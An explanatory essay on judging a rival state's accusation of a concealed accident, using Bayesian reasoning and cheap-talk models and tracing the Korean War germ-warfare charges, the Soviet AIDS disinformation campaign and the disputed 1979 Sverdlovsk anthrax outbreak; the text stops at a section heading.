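# How outsiders judge a rival state's accusation of a concealed accident

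## What does discounting a rival's accusation mean, and when is it reasonable?

Governments sometimes accuse a rival state of causing a harmful event, or of hiding one. The accused state usually denies it and may offer its own explanation. Allied and neutral governments, independent scientists, the press and the public then have to decide whom to believe. Few of these outsiders can visit the site or read the intelligence, but they know that the accuser gains if they believe the accusation. Many therefore discount the claim, which means giving it less weight because of who makes it, whatever the evidence.

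Such accusations have varied in accuracy. The United States correctly attributed a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk to a biological weapons accident, but the cause remained in dispute until 1992. In 1981 it accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using a toxin known as yellow rain in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan, and it was probably mistaken. Because that accusation concerned deliberate attacks, it is useful for judging how far to believe an accuser but of little use for understanding how states conceal accidents. American intelligence agencies still disagree about whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident in Wuhan, China. Outsiders would also have to decide how far to believe a government that accused another of hiding an AI incident, an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its authorised limits.

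### Event, cause and intent

An accusation of a concealed accident combines claims about the event itself (people fell ill, or a system failed), its cause, and what it shows about the accused state's intent or compliance with a treaty. A listener can accept an earlier claim and reject a later one. The Soviet government admitted the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk but blamed bad meat, so the dispute was about the cause and, ultimately, about whether the Soviet Union was breaking the 1972 convention that bans biological weapons.

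Each part of an accusation needs its own evidence. Hospital records can show that people died of a disease without showing how they caught it. Proof that a microbe escaped from a laboratory doesn't show why the laboratory had it, since vaccine researchers and weapons researchers handle many of the same organisms.

The probabilities of an accusation's layers also multiply. Suppose a listener is 95% sure the event happened, thinks the alleged cause is 60% likely if it did, and thinks a treaty violation is 70% likely if that cause is right. The probability of the whole accusation is then 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 40%. The listener can consistently think each step is more likely than not and the full accusation is probably false. An accuser has an incentive not to separate the steps, because solid proof of deaths can make the treaty charge look proved as well.

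### The arithmetic of belief

Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief when evidence arrives, has a convenient form for this problem:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Accusations and denials are both evidence.

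For illustration, say a listener initially puts the chance that a state is hiding an accident at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The listener thinks a rival would make the accusation 60% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 60/20, or 3, so the accusation raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. The accused state then denies it. Guilty governments deny almost as reliably as innocent ones, say 95% of the time against 100%, so the denial has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 and lowers the listener's belief only to about 24%. If an independent investigation then finds evidence that is 20 times as likely if the accusation is true as if it is false, belief rises to about 86%.

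Discounting the accusation means raising the 20% estimate of how often the accuser would speak even if the claim were false. For a listener who raises it to 50%, the ratio is 1.2, and the accusation moves belief from 10% to only 12%. If the accuser would speak equally often either way, the ratio is 1 and the accusation carries no information.

Even then, belief stays at 10% rather than falling. An accusation would be evidence of innocence only if the accuser were more likely to make it when it was false than when it was true, which is a strong assumption about anyone. Distrust of the accuser also should not extend to evidence that other people can check. A listener who gives the accusation no weight and then sees the same independent evidence, with its ratio of 20, still ends at about 69%. So it is reasonable to discount a government's word in proportion to its readiness to speak falsely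 or carelessly, but not to keep discounting a finding that no longer depends on that word.

Evidence that only the accuser has handled deserves some discount, because the accuser may have fabricated it. Suppose a suspicious sample would turn up in 90% of cases where the accusation is true, but the accuser would also fabricate one in 45% of cases where it is false. The sample is then twice as likely to appear if the accusation is true, and a better laboratory would not change that ratio. Investigators therefore care about chain of custody, the documented record of who held a sample from collection to analysis.

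Listeners can also go wrong by counting the same evidence more than once. Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only when the pieces of evidence do not depend on one another. If an ally repeats an accusation after reading the accuser's own intelligence file, listeners still have only one piece of evidence.

### Cheap talk

An accuser's interests matter a great deal, even when it knows the truth and could simply state it. Economists study this problem as "cheap talk", meaning statements that a speaker can make without giving anything up and that the listener cannot check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the founding paper. In its model, a sender with private information sends a message to a receiver, whose action determines the welfare of both. In equilibrium, the sender divides the possible facts into bands and reveals only which band the truth falls in.

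A simple version of the model shows why. Suppose an accident's severity is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Listeners want their response to match the severity. The accuser knows the severity and wants a response 0.1 higher. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual response and the one it wants. If listeners took exact figures at face value, the accuser would add 0.1 to each one. Listeners would learn to subtract 0.1, the accuser would add more, and exact figures would soon carry no information. Broader terms can remain informative. The accuser calls accidents below 0.3 "minor" and those above 0.3 "serious", and listeners respond to each word with the midpoint of its range, 0.15 or 0.65. At a severity of exactly 0.3, the accuser wants a response of 0.4, which is halfway between those two responses, and so gains nothing by switching words.

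The boundary between "minor" and "serious" falls at 0.5 minus twice the accuser's bias. As the accuser's interests move away from the listeners', the bias grows and the "minor" band shrinks, vanishing at a bias of 0.25. The accuser then calls every accident "serious", so listeners learn nothing from the word. In general, when sending a message requires no sacrifice, it can convey less the further interests diverge.

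Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare show that when a sender and receiver want the same thing, an equilibrium exists in which the sender reveals everything. When their interests are wholly opposed, neither does better than it would if the messages carried no information. For accusations between states, the relevant interests are those of the accuser and its audience, since the accused state already knows whether it had an accident. A close ally shares much of the accuser's interest, so it can learn something from an accusation made without evidence. A neutral government that suspects the accuser of wanting sanctions or a larger arms budget can learn less from the same accusation, so the two may reasonably reach different conclusions.

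*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a range and verifiable disclosure, where a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie about it, at the other. Governments mostly operate somewhere between the two. A government can be embarrassed if its accusation is exposed as false, so an accuser with a reputation to lose deserves more weight. An accuser can also move towards verifiable disclosure by showing its evidence, though this has drawbacks.

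### The disclosure dilemma

Publishing intelligence can expose the people and techniques that produced it. If a government prints an intercepted telephone call, the rival changes its telephones, and if it quotes a document that only six people had read, the rival can look for the source among those six. Withholding the material protects the source but makes the accusation much less convincing. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue that states often want to reveal what they know about other states' violations of international rules but hold back to protect their sources and methods. Their book on the same theme, *Secrets in Global Governance*, extends the point to commercially sensitive economic information.

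A government protecting a well-placed agent has to say that it has proof but cannot show it, and a government with no proof can say the same. This dilemma hurts honest accusers and helps dishonest ones. Listeners have to estimate how common each kind of accuser is, which again means relying on the accuser's record.

Carnegie and Carson propose that states share their intelligence in confidence with an international organisation that can keep it secret. The organisation can then analyse the intelligence and act on it, so that outsiders hear a judgement from someone other than the accuser. Their main evidence concerns the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. They find that when the agency became better able to protect intelligence, member states shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The drawback they see is that states with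 intelligence to offer gain quiet influence over the agency. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, also considers such sharing critical to verifying arms control agreements, but sees risks for both inspectors and intelligence services. Inspectors need to look independent, and using intelligence from one interested government can make them look less so.

Silence is ambiguous too, because even a government with good satellites and spies may say nothing about a real accident. In the illustrative example, an accuser that speaks in 60% of true cases and 20% of false ones is silent in 40% of true cases and 80% of false ones, so its silence halves the odds of an accident and lowers belief from 10% to about 5%. If it protects its sources by speaking only half as often, in 30% of true cases and 10% of false ones, an accusation is still three times as likely in a true case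 as in a false one, but silence lowers belief only to about 8%.

Protecting sources is one of several reasons a government might stay silent about a violation. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations can weaken an international rule by revealing how often states break it and by making the violation look more threatening to other states. Governments that understand this publicise violations selectively, so when one does go public, listeners may fairly ask why it chose that moment.

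### Confidence levels

Intelligence agencies can grade their evidence as a partial substitute for showing it. They rate the quality of the evidence behind a judgement as low, moderate or high. This rating, called a confidence level, is different from the probability that the judgement is true. For example, someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times and seen half the tosses land heads can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. Someone who has only heard that the coin may be bent might also say 50%, but with low confidence.

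An agency can judge an accident likely but have low confidence in that judgement. Low confidence means that the evidence is thin, indirect or conflicting, so one good new source could change the estimate a lot in either direction. It does not mean "probably false", as newspaper readers tend to assume. The distinction between likelihood and confidence matters a great deal for the assessments of COVID-19's origin. However, the rating is of limited use to a sceptical outsider, because it is the agency's own description of evidence that the outsider still cannot see.

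### The germ-warfare charges of 1952

Outsiders also had practical reasons for caution. During the Korean War (1950–1953), in which American-led United Nations forces fought North Korea and China, the two communist states accused the United States of spreading disease. North Korea made an early charge about smallpox in May 1951, but it faded by the summer. The main campaign began on 22 February 1952, when North Korea's foreign minister said that American aircraft had dropped insects infected with plague, cholera and other diseases. China's leading newspaper carried the story the same day, with photographs. By 8 March, China's foreign minister, Zhou Enlai, claimed that 448 aircraft had dropped germ-carrying insects over north-east China in one week. *China's False Allegations of the Use of Biological Weapons* (Leitenberg, 2016) recounts that the charges took up a quarter of Soviet media coverage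 between mid-March and mid-April, and that millions of people marched against the United States in Europe, on both sides of the Iron Curtain.

The charge drew on real events. Japan had used biological weapons in China during the Second World War through an organisation called Unit 731, and the United States had given its commander, Shiro Ishii, and his captured subordinates immunity from prosecution in return for their research. Crane (2022), in *Korean War Biological Warfare Allegations Against The United States*, calls the bargain morally questionable and thinks it made the later charges more credible. In the formula, it raised the prior. The charges also had some effect in India and Pakistan, where they fed existing suspicions about how Americans treated Asians.

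China and North Korea rejected offers to investigate from the World Health Organization and the International Committee of the Red Cross. China said the two organisations wanted to gather military intelligence for the Americans. It instead received two more sympathetic groups, first a lawyers' association tied to a Soviet front organisation and then an International Scientific Commission under Joseph Needham, an eminent British scientist who admired China. According to Leitenberg, neither group did its own fieldwork; they accepted what their hosts gave them, as Needham acknowledged to the press. An independent investigation needs people who answer to neither side and can examine the evidence themselves. Needham's commission could not examine the evidence itself, and neither its 669-page report nor its chairman's reputation makes up for that.

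Scientists in Britain, the United States and Australia objected that the reports paired insects with microbes those insects do not carry, and described them as active in cold that would have killed them within moments. In June 1952 the United States asked the UN Security Council to authorise a Red Cross inquiry, but the Soviet Union vetoed it. A second American resolution concluded from the refusal that the charges "must be presumed to be without substance and false". It won nine votes to one, with Pakistan abstaining, but the Soviet Union vetoed it too.

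The refusal counts against the accusers, since a government with a true charge and good evidence has much to gain from an inspection. The American offer is weaker evidence than it looks, because a guilty government that was sure of a veto could have made the same offer. According to Crane, John Hickerson, the State Department official who drafted both resolutions, expected the Soviet Union to veto them and wanted the publicity.

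More telling evidence came out in 1998, when the Japanese newspaper *Sankei Shimbun* released twelve documents from the Soviet leadership's archive, most of them from the weeks after Stalin's death in March 1953. In one, a resolution of 2 May 1953, the new leaders informed Mao Zedong that "the accusations against the Americans were fictitious". Others contained testimony from Soviet officials who had served in North Korea about how the evidence for the accusations was produced. According to Crane's summary, the methods included making false maps of infestation and injecting condemned prisoners with disease.

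These papers raise the same kind of doubt as the charges. Someone copied them by hand and typed them up later, so they carried no stamps or signatures. Weathersby (1998), in *Deceiving the Deceivers*, acknowledged this and added that the testimony came from a power struggle in which Lavrentii Beria, the former secret police chief, was building a case against a rival, and that Soviet security men routinely extracted false statements. She still accepted the documents because their details matched other sources and fitted together in ways that a forger would have found very hard to manage. The Soviet leadership had also acted on them by halting a campaign it had run for a year, which did some damage to its relations with Beijing. Russian archives later published some of the papers, and Leitenberg, in *Soviet, Chinese, and North Korean False Allegations of Biological Weapons Use*, concluded that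 this settled the question of their authenticity.

In 2013 a Chinese journal published a memoir by Wu Zhili, who had headed the health service of the Chinese forces in Korea. Wu wrote it in 1997, and it was discovered after his death. He called the germ warfare allegation a false alarm. His laboratory had found no dangerous bacteria on the first insects that soldiers reported, and his staff found no one made ill by germ warfare in all of 1952. When he told the Chinese commander, Peng Dehuai, that he could not prove an attack, Peng called him an agent of the imperialists. Wu later helped prepare exhibits for the visiting commissions.

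China and North Korea still officially maintain the charge. Two Canadian historians, Endicott and Hagerman (2016), continue to hold in *False Alarm?* that the United States tested biological weapons in the field in Korea. They point to a December 1951 order from the American defence secretary calling for readiness in chemical and biological warfare as soon as practicable, and to archival traces of a covert programme. They also note that Wu himself mentions anthrax on some leaf samples, and they think the American files would have changed his mind if he had seen them.

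The charge is very probably false. The order is evidence of interest in the weapons but only weak evidence of their use, because a government that feared an enemy attack and wanted to be able to retaliate would have issued much the same order. American policy at the time allowed biological weapons only in retaliation. Leitenberg reports that the only biological agent the United States had produced by then was a fungus meant for Soviet wheat, and neither accuser ever mentioned it. Endicott and Hagerman have no comparable explanation for why Soviet leaders privately told their own ally that the charges were fictitious.

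It is harder to settle whether the accusers believed the charge at first. Leitenberg treats the campaign as fraud, "a grand piece of political theater", but Weathersby thinks it began in error. Soviet advisers had warned Chinese field commanders to expect unconventional weapons, so when disease broke out while American aircraft were flying overhead, the commanders concluded that such weapons were being used and reported it. On her reading, Mao denounced the United States before the laboratory tests were complete, and carried on after he learned that the reports were wrong. If she is right, the first accusation was sincere but false. The cheap talk model assumes that the speaker knows the truth, but real governments often don't, so the rate at which an accuser speaks falsely has to include its honest mistakes as well as its lies.

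The case also shows that accusations that look separate can share a source. Tibor Meray, a Hungarian journalist who had reported from North Korea, later wrote that the country's deputy health minister told him his government had learned of the attacks from Chinese soldiers' reports. North Korea and China had both made the accusation, but at least part of North Korea's information came from China.

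### The Soviet AIDS campaign

The AIDS disinformation campaign is an even closer example because it made a false accusation of a concealed accident. In July 1983 the *Patriot*, an Indian newspaper that the KGB, the Soviet security service, used as an outlet, printed a letter from an unnamed American scientist. The writer claimed that the Pentagon had created the disease at Fort Detrick, an army laboratory in Maryland, and that similar work in Pakistan might bring it to India. The letter had little effect, and the next attempt came two years later, according to East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023).

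On 7 September 1985 the KGB cabled its Bulgarian counterpart to ask for help persuading foreigners that AIDS came from secret American weapons experiments "that spun out of control" (the wording is from a translation that accompanies the Wilson Center's *Operation "Denver"*). As support, the KGB said that the press in developing countries, particularly India, had already reported facts to that effect, but those reports came from the KGB's own letter of 1983. A reader who saw the story in an Indian newspaper and again from a Bulgarian source would have taken it for two independent reports.

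East Germany's security service, the Stasi, joined the campaign under the codename "Denver". Its contribution included a study by Jakob Segal, a biologist in East Berlin, which circulated as a brochure at the 1986 summit of non-aligned countries in Harare. By 1987 the KGB was telling the Bulgarians that Segal's writings had drawn a considerable response in Africa. Segal always said he had begun the work on his own initiative. The Stasi's foreign intelligence arm lost or destroyed 90% of its files in 1989 and 1990, so nobody can now say how far it directed him. Russian intelligence acknowledged the KGB's part in 1992, but the story persisted. Surveys in the United States and South Africa have linked belief in AIDS conspiracies with riskier sex and with failure to take treatment.

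On the three layers, the event was real and terrible, the alleged cause was false, and the hint of a weapons programme was based on a real laboratory. The Wilson Center's historians judged the points that the KGB wanted the Bulgarians to spread to be a mixture of facts and lies. Moscow had also weakened the accusation by making similar ones too often. In 1950 its allies blamed American aircraft for Colorado beetles in their potato fields, and in 1952 Soviet newspapers also blamed the United States for foot-and-mouth disease in Canada and locusts in the Near East. An accuser that blames its rival for every pest and epidemic would make the charge whether or not it was true, so the charge has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

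That record belonged to the Soviet Union and is not by itself a reason to discount an American accusation. But both sides had an incentive to accuse. The people judging the American claim about Sverdlovsk in 1980 also lacked evidence that is available now, because the Soviet papers on Korea were still in a closed archive and Wu Zhili had not yet written his memoir. Outsiders remembered a charge of germ warfare that millions had believed, that the accused had denied at once, and that no independent investigator had been allowed to examine.

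## Why was the American claim about Sverdlovsk disputed until 1992?

In April and May 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 64 people in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city of 1.2 million on the eastern side of the Ural mountains. Anthrax is mainly a disease of livestock, caused by a bacterium whose spores can survive in soil for many years. People who catch it through the skin usually recover, but those who eat infected meat or inhale spores usually die without treatment. The Sverdlovsk victims could have eaten infected meat, which would mean a failure of farm hygiene, or inhaled spores, which would probably have come from a military laboratory in the south of the city. American intelligence agencies came to believe that spores had escaped from the laboratory, and Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, confirmed in 1992 that the military was to blame.

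### From rumour to judgement

The first report to reach the West appeared in October 1979, when a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt, close to Soviet émigrés, printed a few vague lines about a germ accident somewhere in Russia that had killed thousands. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) summarises 32 American documents on the case, and the earliest contain no firm conclusions. On 15 October the CIA reported an émigré's story that an accident at a biological warfare institute in Sverdlovsk had caused 40 to 60 deaths in May. Its analysts thought anthrax was possible and already suspected that the city had a weapons installation, but they considered the evidence too weak to blame an illegal store of germs. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the Pentagon, had also heard that the army had imposed a quarantine. It had found nothing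 conclusive by 29 October and still lacked hard information on 9 November.

Knowing about these notes would have given outsiders a reason to be less skeptical of the later accusation. If the agencies had been willing to accuse Moscow on any pretext, they could have done so in October, but they held back. Because the notes were secret, outsiders could not take this restraint into account.

The story became specific in January 1980, when *Possev*, the Frankfurt paper, published an anonymous account datelined Sverdlovsk. Meselson (1988) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* that its author had pieced it together from rumours that grew more detailed over time. According to the account, an explosion at a military facility in early April released a cloud of bacteria, hospitals then took in 30 to 40 new patients a day for a month, and about a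 thousand people died. In February the West German tabloid *Bild Zeitung* ran much the same story, adding that "a Western intelligence agency" had traced the explosion to a factory for germ bombs. In March the DIA circulated translations of two *Bild* articles and treated their details about the disease as support for its own view. If *Bild* had been talking to an agency that shared information with the Americans, the DIA was counting the same evidence twice.

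The agencies found better evidence in their own files. Once press reports had given them a place and a date, analysts re-examined satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring of 1979. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military installation in the city, and signs that the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, had visited. By 16 January the CIA thought recent intelligence had strengthened the case for an accident at a weapons installation, though it still regarded the accident's scale and the germ involved as guesswork.

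Some of these signs were stronger evidence of an accident than others. The Soviet government later said that it had set up roadblocks to keep uninspected meat out of the city, so roadblocks alone fit either explanation, as does the health minister's visit, which the CIA also noted. Decontamination trucks around a military compound and a visit from the defence minister are harder to explain as a response to bad meat. A sceptic could reasonably have judged those two facts much more likely after an accident than after an outbreak from bad meat, but only by trusting the Americans' account of unpublished images and intercepts.

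The agencies then moved quickly from identifying the cause to inferring a treaty violation. A CIA memorandum from early 1980 called the evidence of a weapons agent "though circumstantial, … compelling". On 3 March the DIA went further, reasoning from the dose of spores needed to infect people that the release had been too big for peaceful medical research. It concluded that the evidence pointed strongly to an illegal store and probably to weapons development or production.

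That inference depended on how many people had died and how they had caught the disease, and the agencies knew neither precisely. An American air force summary from that autumn gave a range of 200 to 2,000 deaths. Estimates of the spores released also varied, from tens of kilograms in an army paper of October 1981 to at most 10 kilograms in a public DIA report of 1986. According to the army paper, an interagency working group saw a "high probability" that the Soviet Union still held some anthrax for biological warfare, but thought an active weapons programme at Sverdlovsk only "possible". The government rarely separated those two judgements in its public accusation.

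### The charge of March 1980

In mid-March 1980 the American embassy in Moscow asked the Soviet foreign ministry what had happened at Sverdlovsk. The timing invited suspicion about American motives. Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan in December, and the parties to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention were in Geneva for their first review conference, from 3 to 21 March. The conference was a proper occasion to ask about compliance, but also a good opportunity to embarrass a rival.

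White House officials leaked the story before Moscow had replied, and accusations of treaty-breaking spread around the world. Meselson reported that some thought this ended any chance of settling the matter diplomatically. Within days, the Soviet government replied that anthrax had broken out naturally among livestock and that people had eaten meat from animals sold in breach of veterinary rules.

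On 24 March the Soviet news agency TASS repeated the natural explanation in an article titled "A Germ of Lying" and accused Washington of spurring the arms race, undermining the convention and waging psychological warfare. Four days later the State Department rejected the explanation and the accusation about its motives, and proposed confidential talks between American and Soviet medical, public health and veterinary specialists.

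Outsiders suspected a political motive, and the evidence for one was mixed. The émigré reports and the CIA's first note came before the invasion of Afghanistan, so the Carter administration had not invented the story in response to it. But the analysts changed their minds within weeks of the invasion, and nobody outside the government could tell whether the satellite images or the political mood had influenced them more. The leaks are also ambiguous, since an official might have called a reporter out of confidence in the evidence or merely to get a headline.

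Few declassified records show how allies responded. In August 1980, five months after the public charge, an official of the American arms control agency told a British diplomat that Washington wanted talks about Sverdlovsk, which might later include other allies, because Moscow's replies had been unsatisfactory. Britain agreed within two weeks. The Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Correspondence* also lists a January 1982 cable from the American mission to NATO about Soviet reports of anthrax, so the subject was still under discussion in the alliance. These contacts show that Britain took the charge seriously enough to discuss it, but not that it had its own evidence.

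### The tainted-meat explanation

The Soviet government denied the charge and offered another explanation, which outsiders could at least compare with what scientists knew about anthrax.

The Soviet Union released the details of its explanation slowly. In May 1980 two Moscow physicians, Ivan Bezdenezhnykh and Vladimir Nikiforov, blamed contaminated animal feed in an article that gave no number of patients and mentioned no deaths. In September a Soviet legal magazine described the prosecution of two people for selling meat from sick animals. Soviet doctors gave their full account only in 1986, to the American scientist Matthew Meselson, who recorded it in *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (Meselson, 1986).

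According to the Soviet doctors' account, a wet summer in 1978 had left farmers short of fodder, so the authorities let private livestock owners buy a feed supplement made from ground slaughterhouse waste and grain. A plant at Aramil, 15 km south-east of Sverdlovsk, made a 29-ton batch without checking that its equipment had reached the pressure needed to kill spores, and moved raw and treated material in the same wheelbarrows. It sold the batch between 25 and 29 March 1979. The first animal fell ill on 29 March, owners slaughtered sick animals and sold the meat privately, and the first human patients entered hospital on 4 April. In all, 96 people caught anthrax. Seventeen had the skin form and survived; the doctors classified the other 79 cases as intestinal, and 64 of those patients died.

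Much evidence supported this account. Anthrax was endemic in the region, where the doctors counted 156 outbreaks among animals at 32 sites between 1949 and 1978. Contaminated bone meal had caused outbreaks elsewhere, including one in 1952 that infected hundreds of pigs in Ohio and neighbouring states. Infected sausage had apparently killed 27 people in the Russian city of Yaroslavl in 1927. Wampler and Blanton add that veterinarians had reported animal deaths at Sverdlovsk before doctors reported human ones, as one would expect if the disease had passed from animals to people. Meselson also obtained original copies of the authorities' April 1979 warnings about private meat, so at least part of the story predated the American accusation.

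However, a leak would also have produced much of this evidence. A cloud of spores would kill sheep and cows too, and officials hiding a leak might well have warned people against meat. The order of the deaths could help distinguish the two explanations, but the crucial date, 29 March, came from the accused government. The laboratory tests that matched bacteria from feed, meat and patients were also basic. The doctors had compared the shape of the capsule around the bacteria and how readily the bacteria killed mice, and neither comparison could rule out a military strain.

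A careful reader at the time could also find weak points in the account. About 30% of the patients worked at a ceramics factory in the south of the city, and the doctors blamed their illness on 15 cattle carcasses that reached the factory on 8 April. But 29 people had entered hospital by the end of that day. The doctors said that people fell ill three to five days after eating infected meat, so the carcasses could not explain any case at the factory that began before about 11 April. Readers could have tested the story against a list of the factory's patients by date, but the account that Meselson published in 1988 did not include one.

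The pattern within families was odd too. The doctors believed that hundreds or even thousands of people had eaten the meat, yet they told Meselson in 1986 that no two patients came from the same household. The only child among the intestinal cases was a six-year-old girl, who survived. The doctors said there were so few children because families saved scarce meat for the adult doing the heaviest work, while children ate inspected meat at school. This is possible, but bad meat would not ordinarily produce such a pattern, so the doctors' account depended on this extra explanation.

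### Meselson's doubts in 1980

Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist and long-standing campaigner against biological weapons, became the best-known American doubter, although he began by advising the CIA. Early in 1980 Julian Hoptman, the agency's main analyst on the case, invited him to its headquarters in Langley, Virginia, and put him up at his own home. According to the Meselson Archive, Meselson believes he saw everything Hoptman saw. He may have seen less, because several of the early reports were top secret and he wrote to another scientist in February 1981 that he had access to material classified up to "secret" (Meselson, 1981).

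Meselson's main difficulty with the American claim was the length of the outbreak. The CIA's sources described new patients arriving almost every day for about six weeks. Textbooks of the time gave the incubation period of inhaled anthrax as a few days. A cloud of spores passes quickly, and few of the spores that settle rise again in particles small enough to reach deep into the lungs. On those assumptions, a single release should have caused a burst of illness followed by a rapid decline. Meselson told a House of Representatives hearing on 24 April 1980, "It sounds like the source of infection was continuous."

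The CIA's working group accepted that difficulty and proposed an outbreak in two stages. First, people inhaled the spores and died. Then cattle ate spores that had settled on the ground, and people who ate their meat died later. The American explanation now included tainted meat, as the Soviet one did. Leslie Gelb, a *New York Times* journalist who described the theory in November 1981, pointed out that it required intestinal cases and that no witness had reported one.

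Meselson (2001), in *Corrections and comments on text from Bill Broad*, also argued from that gap that if many patients had intestinal anthrax but the CIA's informants described only respiratory disease, then the informants could not tell the two apart, and their reports were not evidence of how people had caught it. Such confusion was more likely because most of the reports came from people repeating what Soviet doctors had told them. A DIA cable of July 1980, for example, relied on two dentists who had heard from friends practising in Sverdlovsk about deaths from an unidentified "biochemical" weapon. Another, in January 1981, passed on a rumour that victims had died of heart failure, respiratory failure or diarrhoea, a mixture that would fit almost any route of infection.

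This was a sound objection to the two-stage theory, but it did not support the Soviet explanation, which required even more intestinal cases. The informants' descriptions were evidence of inhaled spores if they were reliable, and no evidence of any cause if they weren't. Meselson recognised at least part of this in 1980, when he told the same House hearing that if respiratory disease had been widespread, he could not understand the Soviet explanation either.

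The objection about timing was also reasonable, given the textbooks. It assumed that inhaled spores cause illness quickly, when in fact they can take weeks, but the CIA's specialists had made the same mistake. A more avoidable problem appeared in 1986, when the Soviet doctors gave Meselson daily figures. These showed that 76 of the 96 patients entered hospital by 19 April, with a peak on 10 April, and the other 20 over the following month. This contradicted the CIA's belief in 1980 that patients had arrived at a steady rate, and it made a single release look less unlikely. Meat was still a possible source, since sales would have fallen once police began confiscating it, but there was now much less reason to think the source had been continuous.

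Doubters also cited Donald Ellis, a Russian-speaking professor from Northwestern University who had been working in Sverdlovsk and had noticed nothing unusual. His account deserved hardly any weight, mainly because both governments agreed that the outbreak had happened. Ellis had missed it whatever its cause, so he was about as likely to notice nothing under either explanation. He had also arrived in mid-April, after about three-quarters of the patients had entered hospital. At most, his account counted against the rumours of a thousand or more deaths.

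Other scientists accepted that spores might have escaped but questioned whether this proved a violation of the 1972 convention, which allows defensive research. Their caution was sound, especially while estimates of the amount released depended on uncertain death tolls, but it was not a reason to doubt that a leak had occurred.

### Moscow in 1986

Meselson had been asking to visit Sverdlovsk since 1983, with help from Martin Kaplan, secretary-general of the Pugwash Conferences, which bring together scientists from rival countries. A Soviet official refused in May 1986. But in August the health ministry invited Meselson to Moscow, where he spent three days with Nikiforov, Bezdenezhnykh, a colleague named Olga Yampolskaya, and Pyotr Burgasov, the deputy health minister who had managed the outbreak.

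Meselson's notes show that he asked for original documents and queried some of the answers. He wrote "how?" beside the estimate of how many people had eaten infected meat. Nikiforov projected 14 colour autopsy photographs, which showed bleeding in the intestines, and said that the inner surface of the lungs was undamaged. But the notes also record black, dead lymph nodes throughout the body cavity, including around the lungs. These could have been a sign of inhaled anthrax, which characteristically causes damage between the lungs, or merely of an infection that had spread through the body. Meselson's published summary of 1988 mentions the nodes draining the intestines but omits those around the lungs, which deserved further examination.

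Photographs chosen by the accused government could not prove how the victims were infected. An American anthrax specialist who reviewed Meselson's notes found that some of the data supported intestinal anthrax, but he could not rule out inhalation. He also warned Meselson that nobody knew which data were real or what the doctors had left out.

Back in Washington, Meselson briefed officials on 12 September. He told them that the Soviet story "seemed to hang together", that Moscow had still not explained the outbreak satisfactorily, and that he doubted the thoroughness of the 1980 American study. The State Department complained that he had not pursued "tough questions". The complaint had some merit, since the notes contain little about what the military laboratory had been doing. But the people he met were physicians, and when he later asked Burgasov about the laboratory's purpose, Burgasov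 referred him to the defence ministry.

### The 1988 tour and the American reply

Between 10 and 17 April 1988, Burgasov, Nikiforov and a third doctor, Vladimir Sergiev, presented the Soviet explanation that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak to more than 200 scientists and arms control specialists in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts. Meselson, who had arranged the visit, invited leading American experts on anthrax and epidemics to comment from the platform. He also asked specialists from the CIA, the DIA, the army and Porton Down, Britain's chemical and biological defence laboratory, to attend. Meselson called the explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax.

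The audience could judge whether the story was medically possible, but not whether the case records, dates and photographs were complete or honest, because all of them came from the government under suspicion. Joseph Needham's commission in Korea had the same weakness, although Meselson's panels were free to criticise and he was still asking for an inquiry on the spot. Meselson later acknowledged the difficulty, telling the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette in *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought* that you can make up a false story and "make it plausible by the way you design it". The same article quotes Viktor Romanenko, a public health researcher in Sverdlovsk who knew at once that food could not have caused the outbreak. The Americans at the 1988 meetings had no chance to question someone like him.

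The CIA answered on 12 May with a nine-page report subtitled "The Deception Continues". Among other things, the CIA attacked the Soviet explanation for why so many of the victims were men, which was that heads of household got the most meat and that heavy drinking had left men with ulcers or gastritis. The criticism was fair, because such explanations can account for almost any pattern after the fact. But the report was top secret, so scientists who had just heard the Soviet doctors could not read it. They had only public statements such as President Reagan's December 1987 report to Congress, which called the Soviet account "inconsistent with information available to us". This was the disclosure dilemma again, made worse because the Soviets were offering detailed evidence, even though nobody could verify it.

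Meselson moved closer to the Soviet explanation that year. In a September article, he argued that continued Soviet cooperation could remove "any remaining reasonable doubt that the outbreak was a natural occurrence". On 17 May 1989 he told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that "the burden of the evidence available" favoured infected meat and that the next step was to visit the military facility. In his opening testimony, printed in the committee's *Global Spread of Chemical and Biological Weapons* (1990), he said that, to the best of his knowledge, no nation had a stockpile of biological weapons. Yet the Soviet Union had kept an offensive programme running throughout the dispute, as Frontline's *The 1979 Anthrax Leak in Sverdlovsk* notes.

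"Available" is an important qualification, but the sentence was still too strong. Most of the new evidence since 1980 had come from officials of the accused government, and a guilty government would have supplied something very similar. That evidence was enough to call the meat explanation possible, but not to prefer it to a leak, given that the victims lived in the same city as a military microbiology laboratory. Meselson later said in PBS's *Dr. Matthew Meselson* that the laboratory had seemed a likely source on probability alone.

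### The refusal of access

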